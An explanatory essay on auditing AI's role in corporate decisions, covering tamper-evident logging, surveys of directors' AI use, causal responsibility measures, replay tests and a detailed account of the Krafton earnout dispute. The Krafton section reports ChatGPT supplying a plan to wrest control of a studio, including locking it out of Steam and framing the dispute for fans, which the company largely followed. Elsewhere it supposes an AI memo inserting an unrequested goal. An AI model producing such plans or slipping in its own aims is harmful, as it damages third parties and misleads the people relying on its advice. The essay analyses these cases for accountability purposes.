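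People are also poor judges of their own part in the work. Ten participants planned a trip with an AI and then saw the tool's analysis of the conversation. Afterward, they lowered their ratings of how much of the work they had carried out themselves by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. The sample is small, and seeing the scores may have swayed them, but the result is a reason to prefer logs to people's memories.

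Two graders also used the tool to review how students had used AI in an assignment. They broadly agreed about what had happened, but one gave a student zero and the other kept the original mark of 100. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues more generally that a trace of contributions can't show whether each one was legitimate or who is responsible for it.

### How can an outsider tell if someone has changed the log?

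A company that regrets a decision has a motive to alter the records of it. Tamper-evident logging makes such changes detectable by using a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text. Changing even one comma produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same fingerprint. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so the entries form a chain.

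Suppose the grocery chain's new strategy fails, and someone alters the entry for 09:14 on 2 March so that the chief executive seems to have asked for an admired brand. The altered entry has a new fingerprint, which doesn't match the copy in the 09:15 entry. That person could recalculate every later fingerprint in moments to hide the change, so someone outside the company needs to hold a copy of a recent one. If the auditor received the latest fingerprint on the day of the vote, the rewritten chain won't match it.

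Crosby and Wallach explain in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that the method detects tampering but doesn't prevent it, and only works if somebody checks the log. Their design arranges the fingerprints in a tree, so proving that a log of 80 million events contains a particular one takes about 3 kilobytes of data, compared with 800 megabytes for a simple chain. A single board decision produces so few entries that a simple chain would be enough.

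Neither design can stop someone from logging a falsehood. The chief executive could work out the plan with a chatbot on a personal phone, then type a tidy version of the request into the company's system, leaving a log that is intact but misleading.

### How much happens outside the log?

Three surveys from 2026 suggest that a lot of directors' AI use goes unrecorded: Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, with the Diligent Institute; OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey*; and the Deloitte survey by Cooper and Morrison. MFDF's *Deloitte Survey Tracks Corporate Boards’ Use of AI* (2026) gives further figures from the Deloitte survey.

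| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI for board work | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies | 82% had used it in the past six months | 6% reported a formal policy for the board, and 54% had no guidance |
| OnBoard | 531 governance professionals, including directors | 92% of the directors used it | 63% of boards had no formal policy, and 6% had an enforced one |
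| Cooper and Morrison | Governance staff at 92 public and 14 private companies | Most were unsure whether their directors used it | 51% of public and 73% of private companies had no policy for the board |

The results on use seem to conflict because the surveys asked different people. *Board Use of AI* (2026) explains that Deloitte's respondents were corporate secretaries, company lawyers and similar staff, who often keep the board's records. Many of them don't know that directors use AI, though the directors themselves do. Diligent and OnBoard both sell software to boards and benefit if the lack of rules looks alarming, so their figures should be treated with some caution. Deloitte's survey still points to the same gap, because a company secretary who doesn't know whether directors use AI can't be logging it.

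The AI tools that directors use make logging harder. In OnBoard's survey, 58% of respondents used ChatGPT, 53% Microsoft Copilot, 28% Gemini and 24% Claude. These figures don't distinguish company accounts from personal ones. But only 8% of respondents at public companies in Deloitte's survey said their company provided approved AI tools for board work, which suggests that many directors find their own. About 30% of the directors who answered Corporate Board Member's survey had used AI to summarize board papers. Each may have prepared for a vote using a summary that no colleague saw.

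Records can also be incomplete because people delete conversations. The head of Krafton deleted chats about the plan that ended up in court, but people also delete chats out of habit or for privacy, and an auditor can't tell the reason from the gap alone. If a company system logged the conversation's fingerprint, the auditor at least knows that a conversation is missing and when it took place.

Minutes are less reliable than they look, because someone writes them after the discussion, knowing how the vote went. AI adds another round of editing. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, reports that for now AI mostly summarizes board papers and tidies up minutes (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*). If a grocery director says, "I'm not sure, but everyone else is doing it," the tidied minutes might read, "The board noted the competitive case for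 repositioning." A tool that also had the AI-drafted memo could attribute the memo's reasons to the directors. The secretary's original notes are therefore better evidence than the approved minutes.

### How do conditions disappear before the vote?

A board can be badly informed even when its papers are complete. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, offers a theory of how this happens without anyone making an obvious mistake. For example, an analyst might find, with only moderate confidence, that an option is best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. After a few rounds of summarizing, the executive reads that analysis has identified the best option. Hill calls this loss of assumptions, doubts and dissent "qualification attrition".

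Hill calls the result a formation–authorisation gap, the difference between what someone would need to know to justify the decision and what the person approving it can find, understand and challenge. Shortening a report doesn't necessarily create this gap, because one page can include every important condition, and those conditions can be hard to find in a long report. The problem existed before AI, but AI can add more rounds of summarizing and make each version look more finished.

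Hill's examples concern facts, but the same process can change an organization's goals. Suppose the AI's first answer to the grocery chain was "If margin matters more to you than cheap food, go upmarket." That answer leaves the choice of goal to the board. The one-page summary drops the condition and says only "Go upmarket", which puts margin first, and the directors can't see from it that there was a choice to make. No person or program argued for that ranking, but an auditor can find where it arose by comparing successive versions.

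Comparing versions won't reveal how an early summary limited what people thought about. If the summary omits cost cutting and a director therefore never considers it, the records will contain no decision to reject it. Kim and colleagues' study gives some reason to expect such an effect. In a small sample of requirements that users wrote under the AI's influence, 60% were reactions to something the AI had produced, such as a draft. People tend to improve what is in front of them, and the logs don't show the requirements they would have thought of with a blank page.

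Hill's paper is theoretical and has no data from real boards. Hill predicts that a larger gap makes bad commitments more likely, even when the original analysis was good and people relied on it sensibly. Testing this would require comparing AI-assisted decisions with conventional ones, since human assistants also drop caveats when they brief busy executives.

### Finding the point where the trail breaks off

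An auditor needs a systematic way to find such gaps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) developed one for a very different case, the software that chooses which posts to show users of X (formerly Twitter). X has published much of this code, about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer started from the timeline a user sees and traced each signal back to whatever produced it, until they found the answer in the code or reached something X hadn't released. They sorted their findings into four classes, which also fit a company's files. The grocery examples are invented.

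| What an outsider can see | At X | In the grocery chain |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | A rule that excludes posts over 48 hours old | The strategy director's edits to the memo |
| The method but not the numbers | A factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow | A bonus formula whose margin target the chair agreed verbally |
| That something produced a result, but not how | Labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts | The AI's answer, which depends on the vendor's training |
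| Only a name | A list of "evergreen" content | A line in the minutes about "February's strategy discussion" |

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, some of which hid information that someone investigating goals would want. X's software predicts how likely a user is to like, repost or reply to each post, then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. The weights reflect what X wants from its users. In the published code all 30 are zero, because X sets the real values elsewhere. An outsider can therefore see which kinds of behaviour the system predicts but not which ones it rewards. The code also includes Grok's labels for spam and low-quality posts, but not the criteria behind them.

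They also found code from 2023 that the current system no longer runs. It refers to 36 settings that the release doesn't define, which the researchers would have mistaken for further dead ends if they hadn't checked whether the code was still in use. Company archives can also contain outdated material. The grocery chain may have a ten-year-old mission statement promising "quality for everyone". Unless someone consulted it during the decision, it's weak evidence that the board had long wanted to go upmarket, though an auditor might treat it as proof.

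An auditor can use a list of dead ends to decide what to do next, such as interviewing the chair about the target or requesting information from the vendor. The list doesn't guarantee that the visible part of the record is accurate. An auditor can't be sure that the prompts on file are the ones that mattered, just as outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it published.

### Would full logging make directors less candid?

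People would rather keep some of the most useful conversations private. Birchall describes a director whose company often buys others, and who asks an AI to argue against every deal. The director might stop if a disappointed shareholder's lawyer could later read the arguments, and courts can order companies to hand over chat logs. Singh and colleagues also recognize that provenance records may be sensitive. Strict logging could make the record worse if it led directors to move these conversations to their phones, because the official log would still look complete.

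The strength of this effect in boardrooms is uncertain, and it's a better argument against some records than others. Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021) propose in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* that records be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. By that standard, recording an entire board meeting is hard to justify, since directors could each write down their reasons in two sentences. Keeping a record of the requests behind a board paper is easier to justify. If a consultant had written the paper, directors would reasonably want to know what the chief executive had told the consultant to find.

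Companies can also limit who reads the log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting fingerprints and redacted summaries in the main log and keeping the full text under stricter control. The grocery chain could give the fingerprints to an outside auditor and restrict access to the conversations unless a decision came under review. It could later delete the conversations on an agreed schedule, using Crosby and Wallach's method to prove that nothing else had been deleted. A court could still demand the text, so some directors would still hold back.

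Logging and privacy conflict most over private brainstorming. New goals are likely to enter through a director's private conversations with a chatbot, but people also need the freedom to say foolish things in them. A board could reasonably leave those conversations out of the log and accept that it won't be able to trace some of its goals. In that case, it should at least write down its aims, in order of priority, before anyone uses an AI system. The list would fit on a page and wouldn't reveal anyone's private thoughts.

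## How can an auditor test whether one decision depended on the AI?

To find out whether the grocery chain would have gone upmarket without the AI's memo, an auditor has to compare what happened with a hypothetical case. Philosophers and computer scientists have made such comparisons precise. The auditor can test part of the comparison by experiment, because an AI system can answer the same request again as if for the first time.

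### Writing the decision as a model

A structural causal model uses variables and equations to describe a situation. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses a forest fire as an example. Lightning, an arsonist's match and the fire are each a variable, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An equation specifies how the fire depends on the other two. Lightning or the match alone is enough to start the fire in a dry forest, but a wet forest takes both.

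Suppose the grocery chain's move goes ahead if at least two of three sources favour it:

Move = 1 if Founder + Bonus + Memo ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise.

Founder is 1 if the founder wants to go upmarket, Bonus is 1 if the chief executive's bonus rewards it, and Memo is 1 if the AI's memo recommends it. No real board follows a rule based on these variables, but such a rule can represent a board that gives way to two pressures and resists a single one.

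To work out what would have happened without the memo, the auditor sets Memo to 0, leaves the rest of the model unchanged and recalculates. Researchers call this an intervention.

Before testing anything, the auditor should specify what "without the memo" means. The board might have received nothing, a memo from the strategy director, or an AI memo in favour of staying cheap. The choice matters because, as Miller (2017) points out in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The bonus might explain why the chain went upmarket instead of staying cheap, while the memo explains why it went upmarket instead of closing weak stores, which could also have raised the margin. Here, Memo = 0 means the board received no AI memo and nothing in its place.

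### When no single source made the difference

Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. If the founder opposes the move, the bonus and the memo supply exactly the two votes the model requires. Removing either one would stop the move, so both are but-for causes.

If all three sources favour the move, any two are enough to send the chain upmarket, so removing one doesn't change the decision. This is called overdetermination, and it means that none of the three is a but-for cause of the decision, even though together they produced it.

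The test also fails when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, so her throw is the cause, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later without her throw.

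Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation to handle such cases. Roughly, something caused an outcome if both occurred, the outcome would have depended on it under suitable circumstances, and no part of the proposed cause is superfluous. Deciding which circumstances are suitable is difficult. Halpern's 2015 version lets the investigator hold facts as they actually were, but not invent new ones. If the investigator holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact, so Suzy's throw was the cause.

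The grocery chain's decision could also have had a backup cause. Suppose the founder opposes the move, and a consultant has written a report recommending it, which the chair would have circulated if the AI memo hadn't arrived first. Under the but-for test, the memo made no difference, because the report would have taken its place. But the directors never saw the report, and if the auditor holds that fixed and removes the memo, the move fails. The memo was therefore the actual cause. This conclusion depends on who opened which document before the vote, which an auditor can often check.

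When all three sources favour the move, the versions of Halpern's definition of a cause disagree about whether each source counts as one. Under the 2015 version, any two of the sources together form a cause, and each is only part of one. Earlier versions count each source as a cause, because they let the investigator imagine that the founder had been opposed, in which case the memo would have been decisive. Halpern doesn't claim to have proved any version right, and argues only that a definition can be useful.

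### Three numbers for the same decision

Causation is all or nothing, but people often want to know how responsible each source was. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a source's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that source. If a candidate wins 6–5, every supporter's vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. In the grocery chain with all three sources in favour, one other source must change before any one of them is decisive, so the memo, the founder and the bonus each have a degree of 1/2.

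The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead divides up a total. It treats the three sources as joining the case for the move one at a time in random order. The move becomes certain when the second source joins, and each source comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each receives 1/3. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses this value to divide a group's blame among its members. The paper cites a proof that this is the only rule that distributes the entire total, ignores people's names, and never gives someone a smaller share for adding more to every possible group.

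| | All three in favour | Founder opposed |
|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | None | Bonus and memo |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | Bonus 1, memo 1, founder 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 each | Bonus 1/2, memo 1/2, founder 0 |

The but-for test is the right one for judging a single remedy. Because the AI, the bonus and the founder all favoured the decision, banning the AI alone would not have kept the chain cheap, and neither would cancelling the bonus alone. The board would have had to do both, or do one and win over the founder.

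The degree of responsibility measures how close a source came to being decisive. It isn't a share of the total, so the degrees don't have to add up to 1. In the table, they add up to 1.5 in one case and 2 in the other. *AUDITA* (2026), which describes a system for auditing groups of AI agents, also warns that the degrees it reports aren't shares.

The Shapley value is useful when somebody has to split a fixed amount, such as the cost of a failed refit. In this model, the decision would have been the same without the AI, but an audit report that called the AI "one-third responsible" could easily mislead the owners into thinking that the decision would have been a third less likely.

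### What if the bonus led to the memo?

The three sources have been independent in the model so far, but the chief executive may have asked for the memo because of the bonus. The auditor can add that link with a second equation, Memo = Bonus. If all three sources favour the move and the auditor removes the bonus, the memo now disappears too, leaving only the founder, and the chain stays cheap. The bonus is now a but-for cause, but the memo still isn't, because the founder and the bonus would have been enough without it.

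Adding one arrow changed the verdict. Halpern (2014) sees it as an advantage that two closely related models can give different answers, because people can then argue about which model fits the world. Here they would argue about whether the chief executive would have requested such a memo without the bonus, and emails from before the bonus scheme began might settle it.

Often the auditor won't be sure which situation applied. Suppose the evidence suggests a 70% chance that the founder favoured the move, in which case the memo's degree is 0.5, and a 30% chance that the founder opposed it, in which case the degree is 1. The expected degree is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65.

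Chockler and Halpern define blame as a similar average over what a person believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that a court may care more about what someone should have known. So a director who approved the memo without asking where it came from might deserve blame even if the vote would have gone the same way.

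### Comparing AI-assisted decisions with human ones

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt these ideas to people who work with AI. They object that the Shapley value tends to put most blame on whoever contributed most, which can seem unfair in joint work. Their measure compares two ways of deciding, *a*, in which people use AI, and *a*′, in which they don't. The blameworthiness of using AI for an unwanted outcome φ is

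δ(*a*, *a*′) = max{0, P(φ | *a*) − P(φ | *a*′)}.

δ is the amount by which AI increased the probability of the outcome, or zero if AI made the outcome less likely. Multiplying δ by a discount γ, between 0 and 1, allows for the effort that AI saves.

Suppose the unwanted outcome is that the grocery chain adopts an aim nobody had set, and that this happens in 30% of decisions based on AI memos and 10% of those based on staff memos. Then δ is 0.20, and if the savings justify a γ of 0.8, the discounted figure is 0.16. The framework doesn't specify how to convert savings into γ, so someone has to choose. An auditor tracing a goal should leave the discount out, since a memo's low cost doesn't make it any less the source of the goal.

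The formula rates a way of working, but for a single bad outcome, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin ask whether people alone would have avoided it. They tried this on chest X-rays. A weak AI model diagnosed pneumonia when it was confident and otherwise referred the image to a "doctor", played by a stronger model. Of 158 errors, 73 were avoidable because the doctor would have been right. The doctor would also have made the other 85, only two of which the AI had referred.

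The framework still assigns responsibility for the remaining 83 to the AI and the designers of the referral rule, on the grounds that a responsible system should have asked for help. Asking would have changed nothing, so this is a judgement about proper conduct. Similarly, the grocery chain's chief executive might have broken company rules by using an AI for the memo, even if using it did not affect the vote.

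The researchers could sort the errors because their stand-in doctor could examine every image. Although nobody can have the grocery board decide again without the memo, the auditor can rerun the AI.

### How to run a replay test

In a replay test, the auditor runs the same AI system again with one input changed, to see whether its recommendation changes. To find out whether the chief executive's stated goal produced the AI's advice, the auditor would take five steps:

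1. Rebuild the original request from the log, with the same model version, settings, standing instructions and attached accounts.
2. Run it unchanged, perhaps 100 times, to learn how the system usually responds.
3. Change only the goal. "How can we raise our margin?" might become "What should we do next?" (removed), "How can we keep food cheap, even if our margin falls?" (reversed) or "How can we win back lost shoppers?" (replaced). Run each version 100 times.
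4. Sort the answers by a rule written in advance, ideally with someone who doesn't know which version produced which answer.
5. Compare how often each version puts going upmarket first.

The table shows three patterns that could result. The numbers are invented.

| Version of the request | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As typed | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Goal removed | 35% | 86% | 84% |
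| Goal reversed | 6% | 81% | 7% |
| Goal replaced | 22% | 84% | 25% |

In pattern A, the recommendation changes with the stated goal, which suggests that the AI passed on a goal it was given. In pattern B, the recommendation barely changes, which suggests that the AI has a default of its own, like those that survived pressure in Park's reversal experiment. The company's accounts might also support the move whatever the goal. To rule this out, the auditor can replace them with the accounts of a company for which the move would clearly be a mistake.

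In Pattern C, the system follows the chief executive's goal when given one, but it would also have recommended going upmarket if the chief executive had expressed no goal. The advice is overdetermined because either the request or the system's default would have been enough to produce it. An auditor who only reversed the goal would miss this, because the advice would change with the goal and the system would appear to be simply following the chief executive.

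Replay can also show whether an AI system tends to introduce a goal or did so by chance. Suppose the auditor reruns the request for the memo 100 times. If the unrequested aim of becoming an admired food brand appears in 70 of the drafts, the chain should check its other AI-drafted papers for it. If the aim appears in only two, it still came from the AI, but by chance, and changing vendors would do little to prevent a similar accident.

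### Which step should the auditor rerun?

The chief executive's second request asked for a memo on going upmarket, so nearly every rerun of it will recommend going upmarket. Rerunning the first request, about margin, is more informative. Similarly, Shah (2026) says in *Causal Agent Replay* that when an AI agent works through a series of steps, it usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one where it carries it out. Shah's software changes one step, lets the agent continue from there many times, and measures how the outcomes shift. Asking another AI to find the faulty step by reading the transcript works badly, and Shah reports that the best such attempt on one benchmark was right about 14% of the time.

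When an auditor reruns an early step, all the later steps run again too, so the outcome may change for reasons unrelated to the early step. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a rerun still changes the result. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, instead reuses the original random draws for the later steps, so that only the step being tested varies.

Mahale compared the two methods on an artificial chain of four steps, two of which had no influence on the outcome. The methods picked different steps in 52 of 60 trials. Mahale doesn't conclude that either is wrong, because one finds when the outcome became settled and the other finds which step changed the outcome. In the grocery chain, the request for a memo may have settled what the board would read, while the question about margin determined which options the chief executive saw. Auditors should state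 in their report which of the two they identified.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a step had no influence. In about one in ten runs of Mahale's chain, the decisive step scored exactly zero because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancelled out.

### What can go wrong with a replay?

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Users can often set a model's "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into choosing words, but answers can still vary when it is set to zero. Mahale cites an experiment from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. The arithmetic on a shared server can vary slightly with the number of requests it is handling. This can change a word in the answer, which then affects the words that follow.

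A few runs can therefore mislead. If a system gives its usual answer 90% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time (Khatchadourian 2026, *Replayable Financial Agents*), and eight runs only 43% of the time. The number of runs also limits how small a difference the auditor can detect. With 100 runs, a result of 88% is compatible with a true rate of about 80–93%, and a result of 35% with about 26–45%, so the two clearly differ. With ten runs, nine upmarket answers are compatible with a true rate of 60–98%, and four with 17–69%. These ranges overlap, so the difference could be chance.

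An AI can also reach the same conclusion from different information on different runs. Khatchadourian had AI agents investigate faulty financial records, running the commercial models three times on each case. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases but made the same sequence of lookups in only 26%. An auditor should therefore compare the reasons in the replayed memos as well as the recommendations.

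The auditor's choice of wording can affect the result. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if any one of several replacements makes the run succeed. This suits engineers looking for a repair, but the more replacements they try, the more steps they will find responsible. Similarly, an auditor who tries enough versions of a request will probably find one that reverses the advice, so the auditor should choose the versions beforehand and report the results of all of them.

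The original system may no longer be available to the auditor. OpenAI says that a model it has shut down no longer accepts requests through its standard programming interface. A model can leave ChatGPT sooner. GPT-5.1 did so on 11 March 2026 but remained available through the programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. If the grocery chain's chief executive had used GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT on 2 March, the model would have left the service before the board voted on 16 March. The auditor could still test it through the programming interface, but without any instructions and saved information that ChatGPT had added. A firm that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids this problem, and Shah found that such a model can repeat its answers exactly.

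Missing context is harder to restore. The AI may have used search results, an earlier chat or a file that nobody kept. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the system looks things up again, from a controlled replay, in which it receives saved results. A live rerun may produce different advice simply because a rival has cut its prices since March. A controlled replay requires the saved results and a plan for handling searches the system didn't make the first time.

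The main limit of a replay is that it tests the AI's output, not how people respond to it. Pattern B would show that the AI had a strong default, but the directors might have ignored the memo and followed the founder. The auditor could give the board papers to outside executives, including the memo for only some of them. That would show whether the memo can persuade people like the directors, though not whether it persuaded the directors themselves.

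### Testing rival explanations against dates

For the human side of a single decision, the auditor can use process tracing, a method political scientists and historians use to explain events they can't rerun, such as wars and revolutions. The investigator starts with rival explanations, works out what traces each one should have left and when, and then looks for them.

If the founder was the source of the move, the founder must have favoured it before the AI proposed it, so there should be some sign of that from before 2 March. Political scientists call this kind of check a hoop test. An explanation that fails it becomes implausible, but passing it proves little, since the founder may have favoured the move without influencing anyone.

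Other evidence, which researchers call a smoking gun, is rare but persuasive when found. Suppose a director's handwritten notes from the meeting of 16 March include "most admired food brand", a phrase that appears in no company document before the AI's draft. That would strongly suggest that the director got the aim from the memo.

The auditor can roughly estimate how much this evidence matters. Suppose the founder and the memo seem equally likely to be the source of the brand aim, and the auditor estimates a 60% chance of finding the phrase in a director's notes if the source was the memo, but a 5% chance if it was the founder. Finding the phrase would then make the memo 12 times as likely as the founder, raising its probability from 50% to 92%. Not finding it would lower the probability only to 30%, because directors often don't write things down.

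Dates can also rule out explanations. If the chain signed a contract to refit its stores in February, a memo from March can't have caused that commitment, although the chain may have used the memo to justify it afterwards. If the chief executive was arguing for the move before the bonus rewarded margin, the idea didn't come from the bonus.

Process tracing has weaknesses too. The auditor has to judge how likely each trace would be under each explanation, and people with something to hide can create or destroy evidence. Rival explanations can also both be true. If the auditor finds both a letter from the founder and a quotation from the memo, the auditor should add "both" to the list of explanations instead of choosing one.

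### Can human and AI contributions be separated at all?

An objection to everything above is that people and AI systems influence each other, so perhaps their contributions can't be divided even in principle. Friedenberg and Halpern report a similar argument about groups, made by the philosopher David Cooper in 1968. A delicious stew owes its flavour to the way its ingredients combine, and nobody can say how much of the flavour comes from the carrots. In the same way, Cooper thought, a group may be to blame for something although no part of the blame belongs to any particular member.

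This objection to percentages is often right. When the founder opposes the move, the bonus and the memo are both necessary. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/2 because it divides the whole total and treats equals equally, but the 1/2 doesn't measure anything further about the board. Friedenberg and Halpern note that Cooper would probably reject the requirement to assign all the blame.

Shares can also stop making sense when a source pushes the outcome in two directions. For example, Mahale describes information that directly supports approving a request but also causes a later check to raise a warning. In one numerical example, a step has a direct effect of −0.10 on the outcome and an effect of +0.40 through a later step, for a total of +0.30. The later step would then account for 133% of the total. Mahale proposes leaving the share undefined in such cases and reporting how often they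 occur.

It can be clear that a result depends on an ingredient even when there is no answer to how much of the result is due to it. A cook can test for dependence by leaving the carrots out of a stew and tasting it. With the founder opposed, the chain would have stayed cheap if either the memo or the bonus had been missing. The owners need to know this about both in order to choose a remedy.

This reply works less well for long conversations. Suppose the chief executive exchanged 30 messages with the AI, each responding to the last. If the auditor changes the first question, the AI's answer changes, and the chief executive's recorded second message no longer makes sense. Another AI could play the chief executive, but the test would then depend on how that AI reacts. The auditor may have to treat the conversation as a single source and ask whether the board would have gone upmarket without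 it. The evidence may be enough to answer that, but the answer won't separate the chief executive's contribution from the AI's.

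## What did the Krafton trial show about a plan made with ChatGPT?

The best-documented strategic choice made with AI advice comes from Krafton, a South Korean games company. In 2025 its head wanted to avoid a large payment and consulted ChatGPT about it. The trial that followed made his private messages public, so an outsider can date most of the goals and methods involved to within a few days.

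### The purchase and the earnout

Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, in October 2021. It paid $500 million upfront and promised an earnout of up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) set out the terms and the later events in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, an opinion for the Delaware Court of Chancery.

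The earnout depended on the studio's revenue in its best four consecutive quarters up to the end of 2025, a deadline the sellers could extend to June 2026. Once revenue passed $69.8 million, Krafton owed $3.12 for every further dollar, until the payment was capped at revenue of about $150 million. Within that range, each extra dollar of sales cost Krafton at least $2.12 more than it brought in. The same sale after the deadline would have added nothing to the earnout, so Krafton stood to gain from releasing a successful game late.

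The contract protected the sellers against this. The studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, kept control of its operations, including release dates, as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could fire them only for serious misconduct, such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

### From a forecast to three dismissals

In April 2025 Krafton approved a trailer announcing that *Subnautica 2* would enter early access later that year, when players could buy an unfinished version and comment on it. In May its finance staff forecast that an August release would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. In its own analysis, Krafton valued the studio at about $93.5 million.

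Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase and thought the company had overpaid. On 20 May he told Cleveland that the earnout could greatly reduce the studio's book value and that he would have to answer for it. He also asked whether they needed to rush the release. By early June he was complaining to colleagues about a "bad deal", worrying that he would look like a "pushover", and considering firing the studio's leaders.

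Accounts differ on who warned Kim against this. *不想發2.5億獎金 遊戲執行長聽ChatGPT裁員...奪權大戰落幕* (楊, 2026) says Krafton's legal department did. But the warning Will quotes came from Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, in a message on 2 June. She told Kim that even if Krafton dismissed the studio's leaders with cause, it would probably still owe the earnout if the studio met its sales goal, and it might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Kim had brought in the legal department by then, but Will records no such warning from it.

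Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He told Maria Park this and complained that under the contract "we can only be dragged around". At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio.

Around 5 June, Kim asked ChatGPT what to do if there was no deal. Its answer included a summary with five parts:

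- Present the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust, so that it doesn't look like a large company attacking a small studio.
- Secure "control points" by locking down access to the game's code and the right to publish it on Steam, the main online store for the studio's PC games.
- Prepare a legal defence, with memos on the contract, a log of all communications and outside advice.
- Offer key staff incentives to stay, and line up replacements for any who leave.
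- Combine hard and soft approaches, so that moderates in the studio push for a compromise.

Will found that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations" over the next month. In the opinion, Will matched three of the five recommendations to specific actions. On 10 June, Krafton's lawyers sent the founders a letter demanding that they return to leading the game's development. On 12 June, the company posted a message to fans on the studio's own websites, falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to return. Krafton also locked the studio out of publishing on Steam.

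The two sides discussed a settlement in which the leaders would leave, but the talks stalled. On 27 June Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations, told Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton sent all three leaders dismissal letters on 1 July.

### The ruling and the settlement

The letters gave only one reason, that the three intended to release the game too early. Krafton's creative director had privately favoured an early-access release that year. After Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of the studio's former shareholders, Krafton dropped that reason and argued instead that the founders had concealed how little they were working and that all three leaders had copied company data. Will ruled that these new reasons were pretexts. Krafton had known for months that the founders had smaller roles. Will called the copying wrong, but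 found that the three had done it to protect the studio's work and had not meant to deceive anyone.

On 16 March 2026 the judge reinstated Gill, with authority over the release, and extended the earnout deadline by the 258 days of his absence, to 15 September 2026. The sellers could extend it by another six months. The judge did not reinstate Cleveland and McGuire, because Gill's return was enough to restore the studio's control over its operations. She left damages for a second phase.

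That phase ended without a ruling. Krafton and Gill kept fighting over the launch (Parreno, 2026, *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated*). The game entered early access in May and sold more than four million copies in its first week. On 30 June Fortis withdrew the suit after a settlement, and Krafton did not disclose the amount (Inven Global, *KRAFTON Resolves Management Dispute with 'Subnautica' Developer Unknown Worlds*).

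Gill said that the whole staff would share in bonuses and receive "significantly more" than the original contract specified (GamesRadar+, *Subnautica 2 devs win*). He left the studio again, by mutual agreement. Kim was still Krafton's chief executive in November, when he presented its results (정, 2026, *크래프톤, 영업이익 35.5% 줄었는데 게임스컴 신작 5종 내년 전부 출시 예고*).

### Which ideas came before the chats?

An auditor can sort Krafton's goals and means by when each first appears in the evidence. The table does this using the dates in the opinion.

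| Goal or means | Earliest trace | ChatGPT's likely contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the earnout (goal) | 20 May, when Kim spoke to Cleveland | None |
| Delaying the game | 20 May, in the same conversation | None |
| Firing the leaders | By 2 June, before the first chat the judge describes | None visible, and the five-part summary does not propose it |
| Setting up a task force | Early June, in a chat | The idea |
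| Appealing to the fans | 4 June, in a draft by Yoon | Unclear |
| Locking the studio out of Steam | Around 5 June, in ChatGPT's strategy | The specific step |
| Building a legal file | Around 5 June, in ChatGPT's strategy | The list, though any lawyer might have suggested it |

Kim had the goal before it appeared in any recorded chat, so ChatGPT transmitted it rather than originating it. The evidence for this is mostly what people at Krafton wrote to one another. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Reinstates CEO After AI-Aided Earnout Takeover* (2026) highlights the extensive AI-generated evidence that the judge cited, but those documents are better evidence of the method than of the motive.

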